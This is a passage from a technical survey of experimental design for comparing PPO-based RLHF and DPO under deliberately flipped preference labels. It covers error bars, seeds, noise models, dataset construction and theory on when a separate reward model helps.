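With 1,000 prompts for each arm and flip rate, the standard error is about 3.2 points. The 95% interval is about 1 to 13 points for the invented 7-point difference and −3 to 9 for the 3-point relabeling step. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 1 point and the intervals narrow to about 5 to 9 and 1 to 5. The 1-point disagreement between the two routes would still be too small to detect, because it combines eight win rates and so has a standard error of 1.4 points.

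*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating how many questions an evaluation needs before running it, based on the smallest difference worth detecting and the acceptable false-alarm and miss rates. At rates of 5% and 20% respectively, and assuming independent win rates near 50%, detecting a 7-point difference in robustness losses takes about 1,600 prompts, a 3-point difference about 8,700, and a 2-point difference about 19,600. A test set large enough to establish that PPO is more robust can therefore be far too small to identify the cause.

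Neighboring steps share an arm, so their errors are also linked. If arm B's measured loss is 2 points too low by chance, the relabeling step looks 2 points bigger and the fresh-response step 2 points smaller, while the total stays the same. A surprisingly large step next to a surprisingly small one may therefore come from an error in measuring the arm they share.

### Pairing by prompt

The experimenter can reduce the error without extra work by giving every arm the same test prompts. Some prompts are easier to win on than others regardless of the arm, and comparing the arms within each prompt cancels this shared variation.

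For prompt $i$, let $a_i$ and $e_i$ be the results for plain DPO and PPO, with 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The difference in robustness losses for that prompt is

$$d_i = \big(a_i(0) - a_i(\varepsilon)\big) - \big(e_i(0) - e_i(\varepsilon)\big)$$

The average of $d_i$ is $L_A - L_E$, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. This is the paired standard error in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), applied to a difference of differences. If the four results on a prompt have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, pairing reduces the standard error with 1,000 prompts from 3.2 to 2.2 points, the same reduction as doubling the number of prompts. Pairing does not reduce the standard error if the results are uncorrelated.

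The same paper covers comparisons of more than two models. Six arms form 15 pairs, and a few may appear to differ by chance. One solution is to calculate each arm's drop on every prompt, then use a single repeated-measures analysis of variance to test whether the average drops differ at all before comparing pairs. Prompts from the same conversation or document tend to give similar results, so the analysis should treat them as clusters.

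### Why training seeds must also vary

Using more test prompts measures one set of trained models more precisely, but it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained with new random seeds. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports this variation for DPO on a dialogue dataset. Over 10 seeds, the win rate averaged 84.5% with clean labels (standard deviation 1.4 points) and 79.6% with 40% of labels flipped (standard deviation 1.1 points).

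If PPO varied as much, then with one run per arm and flip rate, training variation alone would give the difference in robustness losses a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Three seeds would cut that to 1.5 and ten seeds to 0.8. More test prompts would hardly change it, so an experimenter with 10,000 prompts and one seed should spend any additional budget on more training runs.

PPO may need more seeds than DPO. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared a reinforcement learning method with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, using three seeds for each arm. The standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.1 points for the fine-tuning arms and 0.5 to 3.9 points for the reinforcement learning arms. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but these results give no reason to assume that the two kinds of training vary equally.

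A new seed should change every random element: which labels flip, how the reward model is initialized, the order of the data and the sampled responses. Within one repetition, arms B to E should share a reward model for each flip rate, so that differences between them don't come from one arm happening to get a better reward model. Each repetition needs new reward models; otherwise, the results could look consistent only because all the policies were trained with the same reward model errors. Chaudhry's fine-tuning arms, for example, shared one set of sampled answers across all seeds, so their standard deviations don't include the variation from sampling those answers.

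Researchers can't fill gaps in the grid with results from different laboratories. The 10-seed study found that 40% flips lowered DPO's win rate by 4.9 points on the dialogue data. Wang and colleagues used the helpfulness part of the same dataset family. Their Llama-3.2-3B model had almost the same DPO win rate without added flips, 85.4%, but lost 15.6 points. The two estimates for this arm differ by about 11 points, which is more than the whole effect in the invented example. Hardware can matter too. Chaudhry saw scores change by up to 2.3 points when evaluating the same trained model on another machine.

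### Parts of the grid that researchers have run

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run all six arms, or even the route from A through B, C and D to E, with labels flipped at known rates. Wang and colleagues came closest, in an appendix to their 2026 paper. They trained Qwen-3-1.7B on the dialogue data using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that has no value model and instead compares each response with others to the same prompt. They then had GPT-5 compare the trained model's responses to 1,000 test prompts with the starting model's. They also tested the reward model without training a policy on it, by using it to pick the best of 20 responses from the starting model.

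| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | Robustness loss at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% | 17.2 points |
| GRPO with a reward model | 55.0% | 54.0% | 48.5% | 6.5 points |
| Best of 20 with a reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 19.5 points |

GRPO's win rate against the starting model fell 10.7 points less than DPO's, a difference of over three times the standard error from 1,000 independent prompts. Taken alone, that supports the surveys' claim, but GRPO's lead was small to begin with. Without added flips, it won only 55% of comparisons with the starting model, fewer than DPO won with 40% flips. At 40% flips, DPO had lost about two thirds of its lead over the starting model, while GRPO had lost all of its lead and fallen slightly behind.

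The best-of-20 results also make it unlikely that the reward model explains GRPO's apparent robustness, since flipping labels hurt the responses it chose even more than it hurt DPO's. GRPO probably looked robust because it had changed the policy so little that label quality made little difference.

The pattern was different with Llama-3.2-3B, for which there are no GRPO results. With 40% of labels flipped, choosing the best of 20 responses lost 10.3 points on both dialogue and summarization, while DPO lost 15.6 on dialogue and 16.1 on summarization. The reward model was less affected by the noise than DPO, but choosing among finished responses is a much less demanding test than training a policy to maximize the reward model's scores.

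This GRPO arm isn't quite arm E either, because Wang and colleagues generated only two responses at a time. GRPO normally subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which with two responses keeps their order but removes the size of the gap. Their version therefore used the reward model much as online DPO does. They also report each result as a single number, with no spread across seeds, and the data with "no added flips" isn't clean, because the original dataset already contains wrong labels.

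*TPMM-DPO* (2026) covers iterative DPO, a relative of arm D that trains a policy over several rounds. With injected noise, later checkpoints became noticeably worse. At a noise level of 0.3, standard iterative DPO scored 53.2, while a version that merges models from earlier rounds scored 58.9. An online arm's measured loss of robustness can therefore depend on the training round.

The fullest comparison without injected noise is still by Singhal and colleagues (2024), who trained arms A, D and E on 50,000 correctly labeled pairs for each of four small tasks with known scoring rules. On a task that rewarded using many different nouns, plain DPO scored 12, PPO 24.9 and online DPO 33.2. Online DPO scored highest on all four tasks, while PPO beat plain DPO on only two. Switching from online DPO to PPO can therefore lower performance, and an experiment with only arms A and E would hide that drop.

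Chaudhry's experiment doesn't involve preference labels, but it's a good model for running a grid. Chaudhry ran six main arms, used 27 runs to search for good settings for the weaker method, and fixed the main predictions and the standard for success before any training. The reinforcement learning method led by 10.9 points on one set of prompts. A seventh arm, which fine-tuned the model over three rounds on newly sampled answers, recovered 3.2 of those points. This may understate the effect of on-policy sampling, because the seventh arm updated its source of answers three times and the reinforcement learning arm updated its source 300 times. An intermediate arm may capture only part of the difference it was meant to represent.

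### A smaller version

Six arms, two flip rates and three seeds require 36 trained policies and at least 6 reward models. Half of those policies (arms D, E and F) have to generate text throughout training, which makes them the expensive ones. A team with a small budget can work in stages:

1. Train plain DPO and PPO, arms A and E, with clean labels and at one high flip rate. With three seeds this takes 12 policies. If the results rule out any PPO advantage large enough to matter, stop there, because there is no advantage to explain.
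2. Add relabeled DPO, arm B. It reuses the reward models from the PPO runs and needs no new responses, so it costs only 6 more DPO runs.
3. Add both kinds of online DPO, arms D and F, for another 12 policies. Their difference shows what the reward model adds when the policy learns from its own responses, as it does in PPO.

Arm C can come later, because it separates the effect of fresh responses from that of continual updating, and neither route uses it to estimate the reward model's share. Intermediate flip rates can also come later, since measuring one drop precisely is more useful than getting three uncertain estimates.

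Stopping early introduces a bias. If a team continues only after seeing a large PPO advantage, that advantage will sometimes be due to luck, and it will tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment. To avoid this, the team can train arms A and E again with new seeds in the final stage and use only those runs for the split, which requires training 12 more policies.

If PPO takes too much compute, arms A, D and F can still show whether a separate reward model makes online DPO more robust, but not whether PPO has the same advantage.

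## Corrupting the labels: kind, amount and where the noise enters

Every arm in such an experiment trains on the same corrupted labels, so the choice of corruption partly determines the result. The flip rate alone doesn't describe that choice. One team might flip 20% of labels at random, and another might use a careless judge that gets 20% of pairs wrong by favoring long responses. Both would report 20% noise, but the random errors largely cancel out over many pairs, while the judge's errors consistently train the model to prefer long responses.

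### What uniform flips do to a preference

The earlier formula for how random flips change $p$, the probability that a label favors the better response, can also be written as

$$p_\varepsilon = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

A preference probability of $p = 0.9$ falls to 0.74 when 20% of labels are flipped at random and to 0.58 when 40% are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two responses' scores equals the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p_\varepsilon}{1-p_\varepsilon}$, where $p_\varepsilon$ is the preference probability at flip rate $\varepsilon$. The gap therefore falls from 2.20 with no flips to 1.05 at 20% and 0.32 at 40%.

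| Labelers who prefer the better response | Gap, clean labels | Gap, 20% flips | Gap, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Label flips shrink the gap between two responses' scores most when the preference is strong. At a 40% flip rate, the gap cannot exceed $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, however obvious the choice. The better response still scores higher, but the scores give much less information about how bad the worse one is.

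Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, conclude from the same formula that DPO doesn't tolerate noise, but the formula also holds for a standard reward model. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* proves that, in both pipelines, the ideal policy improves on the reference policy if the learned rewards keep the true order of the responses.

### Why some datasets tolerate flips

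With limited data, correctly labelled pairs have to outweigh similar pairs with wrong labels. If 40% of labels are wrong, a majority vote is right about 85% of the time among 25 equivalent pairs and about 98% of the time among 101. Training can therefore tolerate a lot of label noise when the dataset contains many variations on a few clear distinctions.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, make this precise for a simplified model. They treat the network's internal representations of the examples as two clusters, one for each correct answer. When the clusters are tight and far apart, the error rate stays near zero until the flip rate gets close to 50%. When they overlap more, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as

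$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where γ measures how tight the clusters are. Halving γ quadruples the requirement. A 20% flip rate multiplies it by 2.8, and a 40% rate by 25.

Chowdhury and colleagues find the same dependence on ε in their analysis of rDPO, the corrected version of DPO. As a rough guide, their 10,000 movie review pairs with 40% of the labels flipped carried about as much information as 400 clean pairs. That may have been plenty to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but it would be very little for judging medical advice.

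Im and Li checked their prediction by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about a model's own behavior. Accuracy began to fall at a higher flip rate on the set whose two classes were further apart. They averaged over 10 runs and saw the same pattern with DPO, IPO and SLiC, another method that learns directly from pairs. They didn't train a separate reward model or a PPO policy, and they measured classification rather than generated text.

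Liang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of dataset can matter for generated text. They flipped random labels in three datasets, trained two models with DPO and had GPT-4 compare the output with fixed reference responses. These are the robustness losses that follow from their win rates:

| Dataset | Mistral-7B, 20% flips | Mistral-7B, 40% flips | Llama-2-7B, 20% flips | Llama-2-7B, 40% flips |
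|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 4.4 points | 7.9 points | 4.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Alpaca Comparison | 1.5 points | 4.0 points | 5.0 points | 6.3 points |
| TL;DR summaries | 6.2 points | 13.4 points | 14.4 points | 21.6 points |

At the same 40% flip rate, the loss ranges from 4.0 to 21.6 points for the same method. Not all of this range comes from the data, because the summaries were judged against the dataset's preferred summaries and the other responses against those of an older OpenAI model. The UltraFeedback figures for Mistral-7B also use a published score for the unflipped condition, so they combine the effect of the flips with any differences between the two training runs.

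### Errors that depend on the pair

People rarely make mistakes uniformly at random. They confuse responses of similar quality, fall for superficial features and misjudge topics they don't understand.

| Kind of error | Pairs most affected | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | All equally | Smaller gaps, same order |
| Confusion between similar responses | Pairs with small true gaps | Smaller gaps, same order |
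| Bias toward a feature, such as length | Pairs in which the worse response has it | Reversed order if most of those labels are wrong |
| Misunderstanding by a weak judge | Pairs beyond the judge's ability | Reversed order wherever the judge is usually wrong |

A simple way to simulate confusion between similar responses is to draw each label with probability

$$P(\text{better response wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{true gap}}{\tau}\right)$$

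where the temperature τ controls the amount of noise. At τ = 1, a pair with a gap of 0.5 gets the wrong label 38% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 4 only 2% of the time. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a similar formula for labels that record which of two pairs shows the stronger preference, and calls this more realistic than uniform flipping.

Raising the temperature τ divides every log-odds by the same factor, so in the ideal case doubling τ has the same effect on the final policy as doubling β, and an experimenter could cancel it by halving β. Uniform flips shrink large gaps more than small ones, so no single change to β can undo them.

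### Measured sensitivity to three kinds of noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs. One used the temperature formula, and the other added random errors to the gold judge's scores before choosing the winner. They trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) with DPO on summarization and dialogue, used a larger reward model as the gold judge, and repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times.

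At equal error rates, the three kinds of noise did about the same harm. Below a 30% error rate, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved on the starting model with 45% of labels wrong, but made it worse at 50%.

These results suggest that the amount of noise matters more than the kind, but only for these three kinds. All three introduce errors independently, and in every pair the better response still has more than an even chance of being labeled the preferred one. None could teach the policy a consistent false rule such as "longer is better". Gao and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to PPO but didn't test this.

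The kind of noise did affect which remedies worked. Gao and colleagues removed pairs whose gold-judge scores were too close, which helped against both kinds of close-pair noise but not against uniform flips. Discarding close pairs removes many of the errors that close-pair noise introduces, whereas uniform flips are just as common among the remaining pairs. A comparison that filters the data for either method can therefore give different results depending on how the experimenters made the noise.

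### Biases that more data won't remove

Suppose the worse response is much longer in a third of pairs, and labelers' bias toward length flips 60% of the labels in those pairs only. The overall flip rate is 20%. Uniform flips at that rate would lower a 90% preference for the better response to 74% in every pair. With the length bias, the preference stays at 90% in two thirds of the pairs and falls to 42% in the rest, where the worse response is now preferred. Collecting more labels with the same bias would strengthen the evidence for the wrong response in those pairs.

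A separate reward model has no obvious advantage when the label errors consistently favor longer responses. It can average out random errors, but if it fits these labels well, it also learns their bias. PPO might even make the problem worse, since the policy can keep writing longer responses to raise its score.

*When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a flip rate for each pair from the length of the responses, how predictable the text is to the model, and the gap between their implicit rewards. If the estimated rate exceeds 50%, its corrected loss trains the policy against the label. Its length features are the average length and the absolute difference in length, which stay the same when the two responses swap places. They can therefore capture a tendency to make more mistakes on long texts, but not a tendency to favor the longer response. To simulate a length bias, an experimenter has to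 make the flip rate depend on which response is longer.

*On Symmetric Losses* also considers one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who always favors GPT-4's responses over an older model's. It shows that one-sided noise is equivalent to uniform noise when the error rate depends only on whether the better response comes first or second in the pair. The equivalence holds for an annotator who tends to pick whichever response appears first, since swapping the positions at random spreads the errors evenly. It holds less well for favoritism toward a model, because a network can often recognize that model's style. The proof also requires error rates below 50%, but an annotator who always favors GPT-4 is wrong whenever the older model's response is better.

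### Weak and hurried judges

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies judges who lack the ability or time to choose well. In most of its experiments, a small language model supervised a larger one on math problems, database queries or safe instruction-following. The small model wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and a classifier built on it then picked the response it rated higher from each pair for DPO.

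Fine-tuning worked reasonably well, and the larger models outperformed the small ones whose demonstrations they were trained on. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the models worse. On the math problems, Ye and colleagues also tried labels from an oracle that checked answers against the correct solutions. DPO did improve the model with these labels, even though the model had been fine-tuned on the same flawed demonstrations, so the bad comparisons were a large part of the problem.

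In each round, the current policy wrote new pairs and a separate classifier labeled them, so the failure doesn't come from training on old responses. The failure also shows that a separate network doesn't protect against label errors when it is the source of them. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, which they list as a limitation, so the study can't show whether PPO would have done better.

They also recruited people to write demonstrations and to compare responses in 30 to 60 seconds each. DPO did improve the model with these comparisons, though the improvement was slow or leveled off, depending on β. The results looked most like the simulations with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, probably because the task was easy enough to judge quickly. A time limit doesn't guarantee noisy labels, so experimenters should measure how often their judges disagree with the gold judge.

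The most informative control for a weak judge's labels is a second dataset with labels flipped uniformly at random at the same error rate. If PPO loses less performance than DPO when trained on the uniformly flipped labels but not when trained on the weak judge's labels, its advantage probably depends on errors that average out.

### Existing noise

Most human datasets contain noisy labels even at "0% added noise". Gao and colleagues list published noise estimates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers' preferences, and similar or higher rates for AI judges and reward models. Im and Li avoided the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset because earlier work put its noise at about 25% to 30%. These figures count disagreement with experts or another reference, so some of that disagreement may be legitimate differences of opinion.

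Added flips also correct some of the existing errors. If a share $e_0$ of the labels is already wrong, the total error rate after random flips is

$$e = e_0(1-\varepsilon) + (1-e_0)\,\varepsilon$$

If 25% of labels are wrong before any noise is added ($e_0$ = 25%), conditions described as having 0%, 20% and 40% noise actually have 25%, 35% and 45% of their labels wrong. The 45% rate is in the range where Gao and colleagues saw performance fall steeply.

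Existing noise can also hide the effect being studied. If PPO copes better than DPO with the 25% of labels that were wrong originally, it will look better in the "clean" condition. Readers will take this for a general advantage, but part of it is robustness, which the robustness loss misses because it measures only the further damage from added flips.

Without added label flips, Liang and colleagues' noise-resistant method beat DPO by 16 points on TL;DR with Mistral-7B, which they took as a sign that the dataset was already noisy. It may be, but their method also filters the data and generates new responses, which could help even with perfect labels. On UltraFeedback, the same comparison gave a difference of only 0.5 points.

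*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* shows that a single label often carries too little information for an algorithm to tell whether it was flipped. If the prior probability of a flip is 50%, even someone who knows the true score gap $d$ will guess wrong about whether the label was flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Reliably repairing the labels of close pairs requires several labels per pair or a trusted judge.

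### Filtering out close pairs

Some experimenters remove close pairs before adding noise, as Chowdhury and colleagues did by requiring a minimum difference between the gold scores of two movie reviews. This makes the unflipped labels more trustworthy, but it also changes the effect of the noise. The remaining pairs are easier to tell apart, so a model can more easily learn the correct preferences despite some wrong labels. But each flip now reverses a clear preference, whereas a flip between two nearly identical reviews does little harm.

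There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel, or to be equally strong for PPO and DPO. A report should give the distribution of gold score gaps before and after filtering and, if possible, results on both the filtered and unfiltered data. If the noise depends on the gap, the experimenters also have to reset the noise temperature after filtering, because removing close pairs lowers the error rate.

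The way experimenters build pairs also affects whether correct labels can expose wrong ones. Chowdhury and colleagues formed six pairs from each set of four reviews, so each review could appear in up to three pairs. If B is wrongly labeled better than A, correct labels showing that A beats C and C beats B can expose the mistake. Gao and colleagues instead split eight responses into four separate pairs, which removes this check.

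### Making the noisy dataset

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide a good template for the procedure in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, although they compared amounts of data rather than PPO and DPO. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label 300,000 pairs twice, once by always choosing the higher-scoring response and once by drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry model. The two sets of labels differed in 33.6% of pairs. They drew the noisy labels once and kept them fixed. For each size of reward model, they used the same initial weights, order of training pairs and test responses in both conditions.

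For a comparison of PPO and DPO, the steps are:

1. Fine-tune the starting model before adding any noise. Many teams fine-tune on the chosen responses, and if they do this after flipping, the errors enter the reference policy as well as the preference labels.
2. Relabel every pair with the gold judge, and say whether the judge always picks the higher score or draws labels at random. In the second case, about a third of labels may already differ from the judge's ranking before anyone flips them.
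3. Draw the flips once for each training seed and save them. If the training code draws new flips in every epoch, a pair can be wrong in one epoch and right in the next, so neither method can memorize a fixed set of wrong labels. That would remove the overfitting that the surveys blame for DPO's weakness.
4. Make the noise levels overlap. Give each pair a random number between 0 and 1 and flip its label if the number is below ε. The pairs flipped at 20% are then also flipped at 40%, so the comparison between levels doesn't depend on two unrelated draws.
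5. Give both methods the same flipped pairs. The poisoning experiments described earlier found that a few carefully chosen pairs can do far more damage than random ones, so an equal flip rate doesn't guarantee equal harm.
6. Measure the actual error rate, both overall and separately for close pairs, clear pairs and pairs in which the worse response is longer.

The team must also decide whether to flip the validation labels, which people often use to choose settings and checkpoints. Flipping them simulates a developer who has only noisy data, while leaving them clean simulates one who has paid for a small trusted set. Either choice is reasonable if the team treats both methods the same way and reports which it made.

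The choice makes a large difference because the flip formula also applies to measured accuracy. With 40% of validation labels flipped, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 58%, and one with 80% scores 56%. On 654 pairs, the size of the Golden HH test set, the standard error of each score is about 1.9 points, so the better model could easily look worse. The final test labels should always stay clean.

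## Measuring what the reward model contributes

Even when PPO-style RLHF and DPO train on the same corrupted pairs, an experimenter has to work out how much of any difference comes from the reward model. Theory shows when a separate reward model makes no difference, and which departures from those conditions favor having one.

### When the two methods tie

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the final policies by their value. A policy's value is its score on the KL-penalized objective that both methods start from, computed with the true reward instead of a learned one.

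Suppose the reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy class includes the best policy for that reward. With unlimited data, no flipped labels, and perfect optimization, the reward model recovers the true reward up to a constant, and reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest value. The same policy minimizes the DPO loss, so both methods produce it.

Label flips break one of these conditions, because in general no reward function fits the flipped labels exactly. For example, if three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, a 40% flip rate shrinks each gap of 1 to 0.185 and the gap of 2 to 0.31. The two smaller gaps add up to 0.37 rather than 0.31, so no three scores fit all the labels, and both methods can only approximate them.

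PPO and DPO still perform equally well if the implicit reward and the reward model can produce exactly the same sets of scores. Both are then fitted to the same labels with the same loss function, so they reach the same best fit, and the DPO policy is already optimal for it. Shi and colleagues prove this for unflipped labels, but no step of the proof requires the labels to be correct. In this ideal case, the two robustness losses are therefore equal at every flip rate. If PPO loses less in a real experiment, the cause must be a difference in what the two models can represent, limited data, or imperfect training.

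### When a model is too limited

A model is misspecified if no setting of its weights gives the right answer. The proofs by Shi and colleagues cover each combination, still with unlimited data and no flips:

| Reward model | Policy | Higher value | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Tie | No gap to close |
| Adequate | Too limited | RLHF, or a tie | Can fail to close the gap |
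| Too limited | Adequate | DPO, or a tie | No gap to close |
| Too limited | Too limited in the same way | Tie | Can beat both |
| Too limited | Too limited in a different way | Either | No general result |

One of their examples shows how a limited policy hurts DPO. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. A and B each have a reward of 12, and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy picks each response a third of the time, and β is 1. The design of the policy being trained forces the log-probability of C to lie halfway between those of A and B, and caps the odds between A and B at about 55 to 1.

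DPO is trained to match the labels. Labelers split evenly between A and B, so DPO makes them equally likely, which leaves C equally likely too. The resulting policy is the same as the reference policy and has a value of 8.0. RLHF is given the rewards, so it doesn't have to match the labels. It makes B unlikely, which loses no reward because A is just as good, and picks A 87% of the time and C only 12%. That policy has a value of 9.9.

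New pairs don't help DPO here, because online DPO ends up at the reference policy even when all the pairs it generates are labeled correctly and its sampler is designed to bring its loss closer to the RLHF objective.

If the reward model is restricted instead, the result reverses. A reward model that must score C halfway between A and B learns to give all three the same score, so RLHF returns the reference policy, which has a value of 8.0. An unrestricted DPO policy almost stops writing C and reaches a value of 11.6.

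When both models have the same limitation, online DPO can outperform RLHF and ordinary DPO. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0 for A, B and C, RLHF and ordinary DPO both reach about 15.6, while online DPO reaches 20.3. However, this version of online DPO gets labels based on the true preferences. Arm D of the grid has only a reward model trained on the noisy pairs, so it may not gain as much.

### The same examples with flipped labels

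These results concern performance with clean labels rather than robustness. In the three-response example, flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the learned gap between a good response and the useless one from 12 to 1.39.

| Which model is limited | Method | Value, clean labels | Value, 20% flips | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | RLHF | 9.9 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| Policy | DPO | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
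| Reward model | RLHF | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Reward model | DPO | 11.6 | 10.5 | 1.1 |

When the policy is limited, label noise removes RLHF's whole advantage. The estimated reward for avoiding C becomes too small to outweigh the KL penalty, so the policy stays at the reference. When the reward model is limited, DPO's performance can fall further because it is better with clean labels. In both cases, the method that was better with clean labels has the larger robustness loss, and the method that learned nothing looks perfectly robust.

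The amount of value RLHF loses to label noise also depends on β. If the experimenter lowers β from 1 to 0.1 when training on the noisy labels, the policy favors A again and its value, still measured with β = 1, returns to 9.9. An experimenter who keeps β fixed would blame the reward model for a loss that retuning β removes.

Shi and colleagues tested the limited models without flipping any labels. They trained gpt2-large on a safety dataset, using a published harmlessness reward model as the gold judge and three seeds per experiment. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when the policy was limited and the gold judge itself was the reward model. Online DPO did better when the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was limited too.

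The DPO results partly reflect better labels. Online DPO learned from the gold judge's preference probabilities, while RLHF with a limited reward model had only that model's scores. The RLHF runs also used a squared loss instead of PPO because it was more stable. The experiment supports the theory about limited models, but it doesn't compare two scorers trained on the same pairs.

### How much data each scorer needs

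With limited data, a reward model could have an advantage even if both models can represent the right answer, because DPO has to learn something more complicated.

A reward model judges a finished response, while a policy chooses one token at a time. To choose the first token well, the policy has to account for how good the rest of the response is likely to be. For each token $y_t$ before the last, the ideal DPO policy therefore has to capture

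$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^*(s)}{\beta}\Big)\right]$$

where $s$ is the next token and $q^*$ at the last token is the reward of the whole response. This mixes the reward with the habits of the reference policy. A reward that depends on a few simple features can turn into a token-level target that depends on many.

Shi and colleagues prove that this can matter in a small artificial task. Each response has two tokens, represented by $d$ numerical features, and only $k$ of those features affect the first token's contribution to the reward. The reward model therefore has to learn $k$ nonzero weights for the first token. DPO has to learn the same weights plus a correction for the expected value of the second token, and Shi and colleagues chose the features so that this correction can involve all $d$ of them.

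They measure error as the average squared mistake in the score gap over the training pairs. With $n$ pairs, and ignoring constants, the errors are as follows:

| Method | Order of the error | With $d = 100$, $k = 5$, $n = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model limited to $k$ nonzero weights | $k \log d / n$ | 0.0005 |
| Reward model with a penalty on large weights | $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ | 0.021 |
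| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.002 |

The reward model with only five nonzero weights has less than a quarter of DPO's error, but finding the best five of 100 features by brute force requires checking about 75 million combinations. The penalty is a practical alternative, but its guaranteed error is about ten times larger than DPO's. Its guarantee is better than $d/n$ only below about 430 pairs, while the proof that DPO can't beat $d/n$ requires about 46,000 pairs. In practice, a reward model trained with the penalty could still do better than its guarantee.

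Ordinary reward model training uses neither method, and on this task it has the same $d/n$ guarantee as DPO. The theorem therefore shows an advantage only for a reward model explicitly trained to favor simple solutions. Large networks may favor simple solutions without such training, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

The other assumptions are also narrow:

- The second token repeats the first in every training response.
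- Both methods already know the correct weights for the second token.
- The reference policy's choice of second token doesn't depend on the first.
- The training pairs vary about equally in every direction of the feature space.
- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with no flips.

The theorem doesn't extend directly to responses of three or more tokens, though Shi and colleagues expect the same problem there.

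Shi and colleagues' experiment on this point is closer to ordinary practice. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same fine-tuned gpt2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. The reward model's advantage appeared as the number of pairs fell. Both models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs, so DPO wasn't simply failing to fit the data. Both used the same settings, including a learning rate of 0.0001, and the researchers say they didn't tune them extensively. A different learning rate could change the size of the gap.

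None of this work used flipped labels, but it offers one of the better theoretical reasons to expect a reward model to resist them, because a scorer that needs less data can better tolerate noise that makes each pair less informative. As explained earlier, a 40% flip rate can multiply the number of pairs needed by 25, even with a loss that corrects for the flips. If that factor applied to both methods here, DPO's error would rise from 0.002 to 0.05, and that of the reward model with five nonzero weights from 0.0005 to 0.012. The ratio between the errors would stay the same, but DPO's scores would lose about four times as much accuracy.

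### Learning to judge and learning to write

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2026), by Swamy and colleagues, also uses the idea that rewards are simpler than policies. As Shi and colleagues summarize it, the paper first shows that the methods perform equally well when the reward model and policy can represent the same things. It then proposes that reward modeling helps when the true reward is simpler than the best policy, because learning the reward first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The argument concerns how much data and searching each method needs, and it applies even if every label is correct.

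One version of the idea is that judging a response is easier than writing one, just as most people can recognize a good joke more easily than they can invent one. A DPO policy uses one network for both, so learning to write responses might make it less accurate at judging them.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this explanation doesn't work for ranking accuracy. An implicit reward depends on how much training has changed a response's probability, so a policy can rank a correct answer above a wrong one while both remain extremely unlikely. If the reference policy produces correct answers one time in a billion, making them 100 times as likely gives them a much higher implicit reward, but the policy will still almost never produce one.

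They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy even when finding one is very hard. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, although the policy that defines the implicit reward produced no valid routes.

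The difficulty of generating text could still explain why a DPO policy produces worse text than a PPO policy, but not why DPO's implicit reward is less accurate than an explicit reward model at ranking responses.

### Why wording affects implicit rewards

Razin and colleagues then looked for another explanation by training explicit and implicit reward models that differed only in how they compute the reward. Both were trained on the same pairs, with the same loss and from the same starting model. The explicit reward depends on the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit reward depends on the probability of each token.

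The difference affects how a lesson from one pair spreads to other responses. If training changes only the linear layer, one step on a pair changes the explicit score of a new response $\bar y$ by

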